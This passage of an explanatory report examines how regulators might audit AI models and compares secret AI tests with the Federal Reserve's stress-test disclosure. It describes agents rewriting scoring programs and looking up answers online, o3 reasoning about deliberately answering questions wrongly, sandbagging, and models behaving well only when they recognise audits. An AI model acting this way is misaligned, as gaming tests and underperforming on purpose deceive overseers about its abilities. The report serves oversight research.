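| Hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues | AI auditor, chat only | Found in 35.5% of runs |
| Hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues | AI auditor, best tool | Found in 58.0% of runs |
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Human teams | Found by 3 of 4 teams |
| Sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues | Human team, no training of models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
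| Sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues | Same team, training allowed | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

The most useful finding for regulators is that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full ability. This worked on every sandbagger. It was not a reliable way to identify sandbaggers, because some harmless models improved too, but a regulator can measure what a model can do without knowing whether it was holding back. The regulator can have the model trained briefly, test it again and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now.

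The method may work less well on a model that underperforms to serve its own goals than on one trained to underperform. It also requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack. The tests in the contest had clear right answers, and open-ended tasks may be harder.

### Leaked questions, recognised tests and easy faults

A test can leak in two ways. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or an agent with internet access may find the answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list documented cases of the second kind. Agents doing hacking exercises found the solutions in blog posts, and web-browsing agents opened the dataset that contained their questions. Coding agents looked up the corrected version of a program in its change history. Others rewrote the scoring program so that it reported success.

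Keeping the questions off the internet prevents most of this, but a developer can still record the questions an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's own servers. One round of testing may therefore make the test unreliable for that developer's models. To keep the test reusable, a regulator would have to run the model on its own computers or trust the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

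Evaluation awareness is harder to prevent, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. In a 2025 experiment by researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell tests from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at telling the two apart.

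Recognising a test does harm only if the model then behaves differently. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for a high score on physics questions and should therefore answer some of them wrongly. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Evaluators found both cases because they could read the model's reasoning, and the score alone would not have revealed the second.

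If an auditor would find a fault 60% of the time, but the model recognises half of all audits and behaves perfectly in those, the auditor will find it only 30% of the time. Planted-fault exercises can miss this loss completely unless someone has trained the doctored models to behave differently under test. Regulators of diesel cars solved the same problem by measuring emissions on the road. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI did for common faults with its simulated conversations.

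The seeding formula also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs were easier to find, because narrow training like theirs leaves clear traces inside a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. They also had no way to credit the auditor for finding real faults already in the original model, so nobody could apply the formula to their results.

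Taylor and colleagues think the bias could go in either direction. Their models were trained directly to underperform, so their written reasoning did not reveal the sandbagging. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, but it might also adapt when evaluators tried to draw out its abilities.

Since nobody knows the size of this bias, a bad result is more informative than a good one. The scanners missed standard flaws that the industry's own rules required them to look for, and they would be unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones. An evaluator that finds every planted fault has shown only that it can find faults of that kind.

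### The Federal Reserve's confidential models

Tests like these depend on surprise, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company being tested fairly. American bank regulators have argued about this for years. Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has estimated every year how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, the result has partly determined the bank's capital requirement. If a bank starts with capital worth 12% of its risk-weighted assets, the Fed's models project a low of 9%, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%, it must hold an additional buffer of 3.5%.

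The Fed published each year's recession scenario, but until recently it gave only partial descriptions of the 21 models that turned the scenario into losses. It feared that banks with full details would change their business to improve their results without reducing their risk. They might all move into assets for which the models projected low losses, or copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, so that every bank would miss the same risks.

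Banks replied that they could not check or contest a number that cost them a lot of money. Their trade associations sued in December 2024. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* reports their claim that the test violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed, saying that the programme had operated without "any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

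In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of each model, along with its known limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered. The public would be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. The Fed expected fairer treatment of banks and better models, because academics and analysts would be able to find mistakes. Waller, a Fed governor, supports the proposal with the same two arguments in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025).

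Another governor, Michael Barr, voted against the proposals. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that disclosure would turn the test into an "ossified exercise" and give "illusory comfort". He expected banks to game the published models and the Fed to choose less conservative ones. A month earlier, he had compared full disclosure to giving out an exam in advance, according to *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

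The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Starting in 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Nobody can yet tell whether Barr was right. All the large banks passed the 2026 test, but they had also passed under the old rules, and we can learn little from a pass until a recession comes. Banks have an incentive to game a disclosed model, just as they apparently had an incentive to under-report value-at-risk, and the Fed will have to look for signs of gaming in what they buy.

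Two proposals would have avoided an all-or-nothing choice about disclosure. Guynn's *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing* describes one from the economists Feldberg and Metrick, who would publish a test's detailed results but not the models and scenarios behind them. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would stop using the test to set capital. According to 鲍, Appel wants supervisors to use it flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then keep some of the test secret with much less unfairness, because no requirement would follow automatically from the result.

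### What secret AI tests would face

An AI regulator has stronger reasons for secrecy than the Fed had. A developer that knows a test's questions can train a model to handle them while leaving its other behaviour mostly unchanged, whereas a bank that knows the Fed's equations still has to buy or sell something to change its result.

It would meet the same legal objection as soon as a bad result harmed a company. In the European Union, the Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine under the AI Act. A provider could hardly answer a finding based on questions it was not allowed to see. The American scheme for classified cyber testing avoids most of this problem for now because taking part is voluntary. If poor results began to delay releases in practice, developers would have much the same complaint as the banks.

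They would sometimes be right on the facts. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one benchmark that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict marking in another that understated a different Claude model's performance by 17%. Evaluators found both errors by examining the test records. In a dangerous-capability test, such a bug would let a dangerous model pass, and the developer would have no reason to complain. An opposite error could block a safe model, and if the test was secret, the developer could not show what had gone wrong.

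The diesel case suggests a way round the problem. The emissions limit was public, but regulators kept the checks they added afterwards secret, and a suspicious reading led to an investigation in which the manufacturer could examine the evidence and respond. An AI regulator could likewise publish the threshold, the scoring rules and some sample questions, and keep the rest secret. A bad result would trigger a fuller evaluation with the developer present, rather than an automatic penalty. An independent reviewer with security clearance could hear disputes about individual questions, and the regulator could publish old questions once it had replaced them.

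Held-out tests would cost more than a fixed benchmark, because someone has to keep writing good questions, and few people can do that for subjects such as virology. The public also couldn't judge whether the current questions were any good. The regulator could partly make up for that by having outsiders plant faults in models before testing them, and then publishing how many it found.
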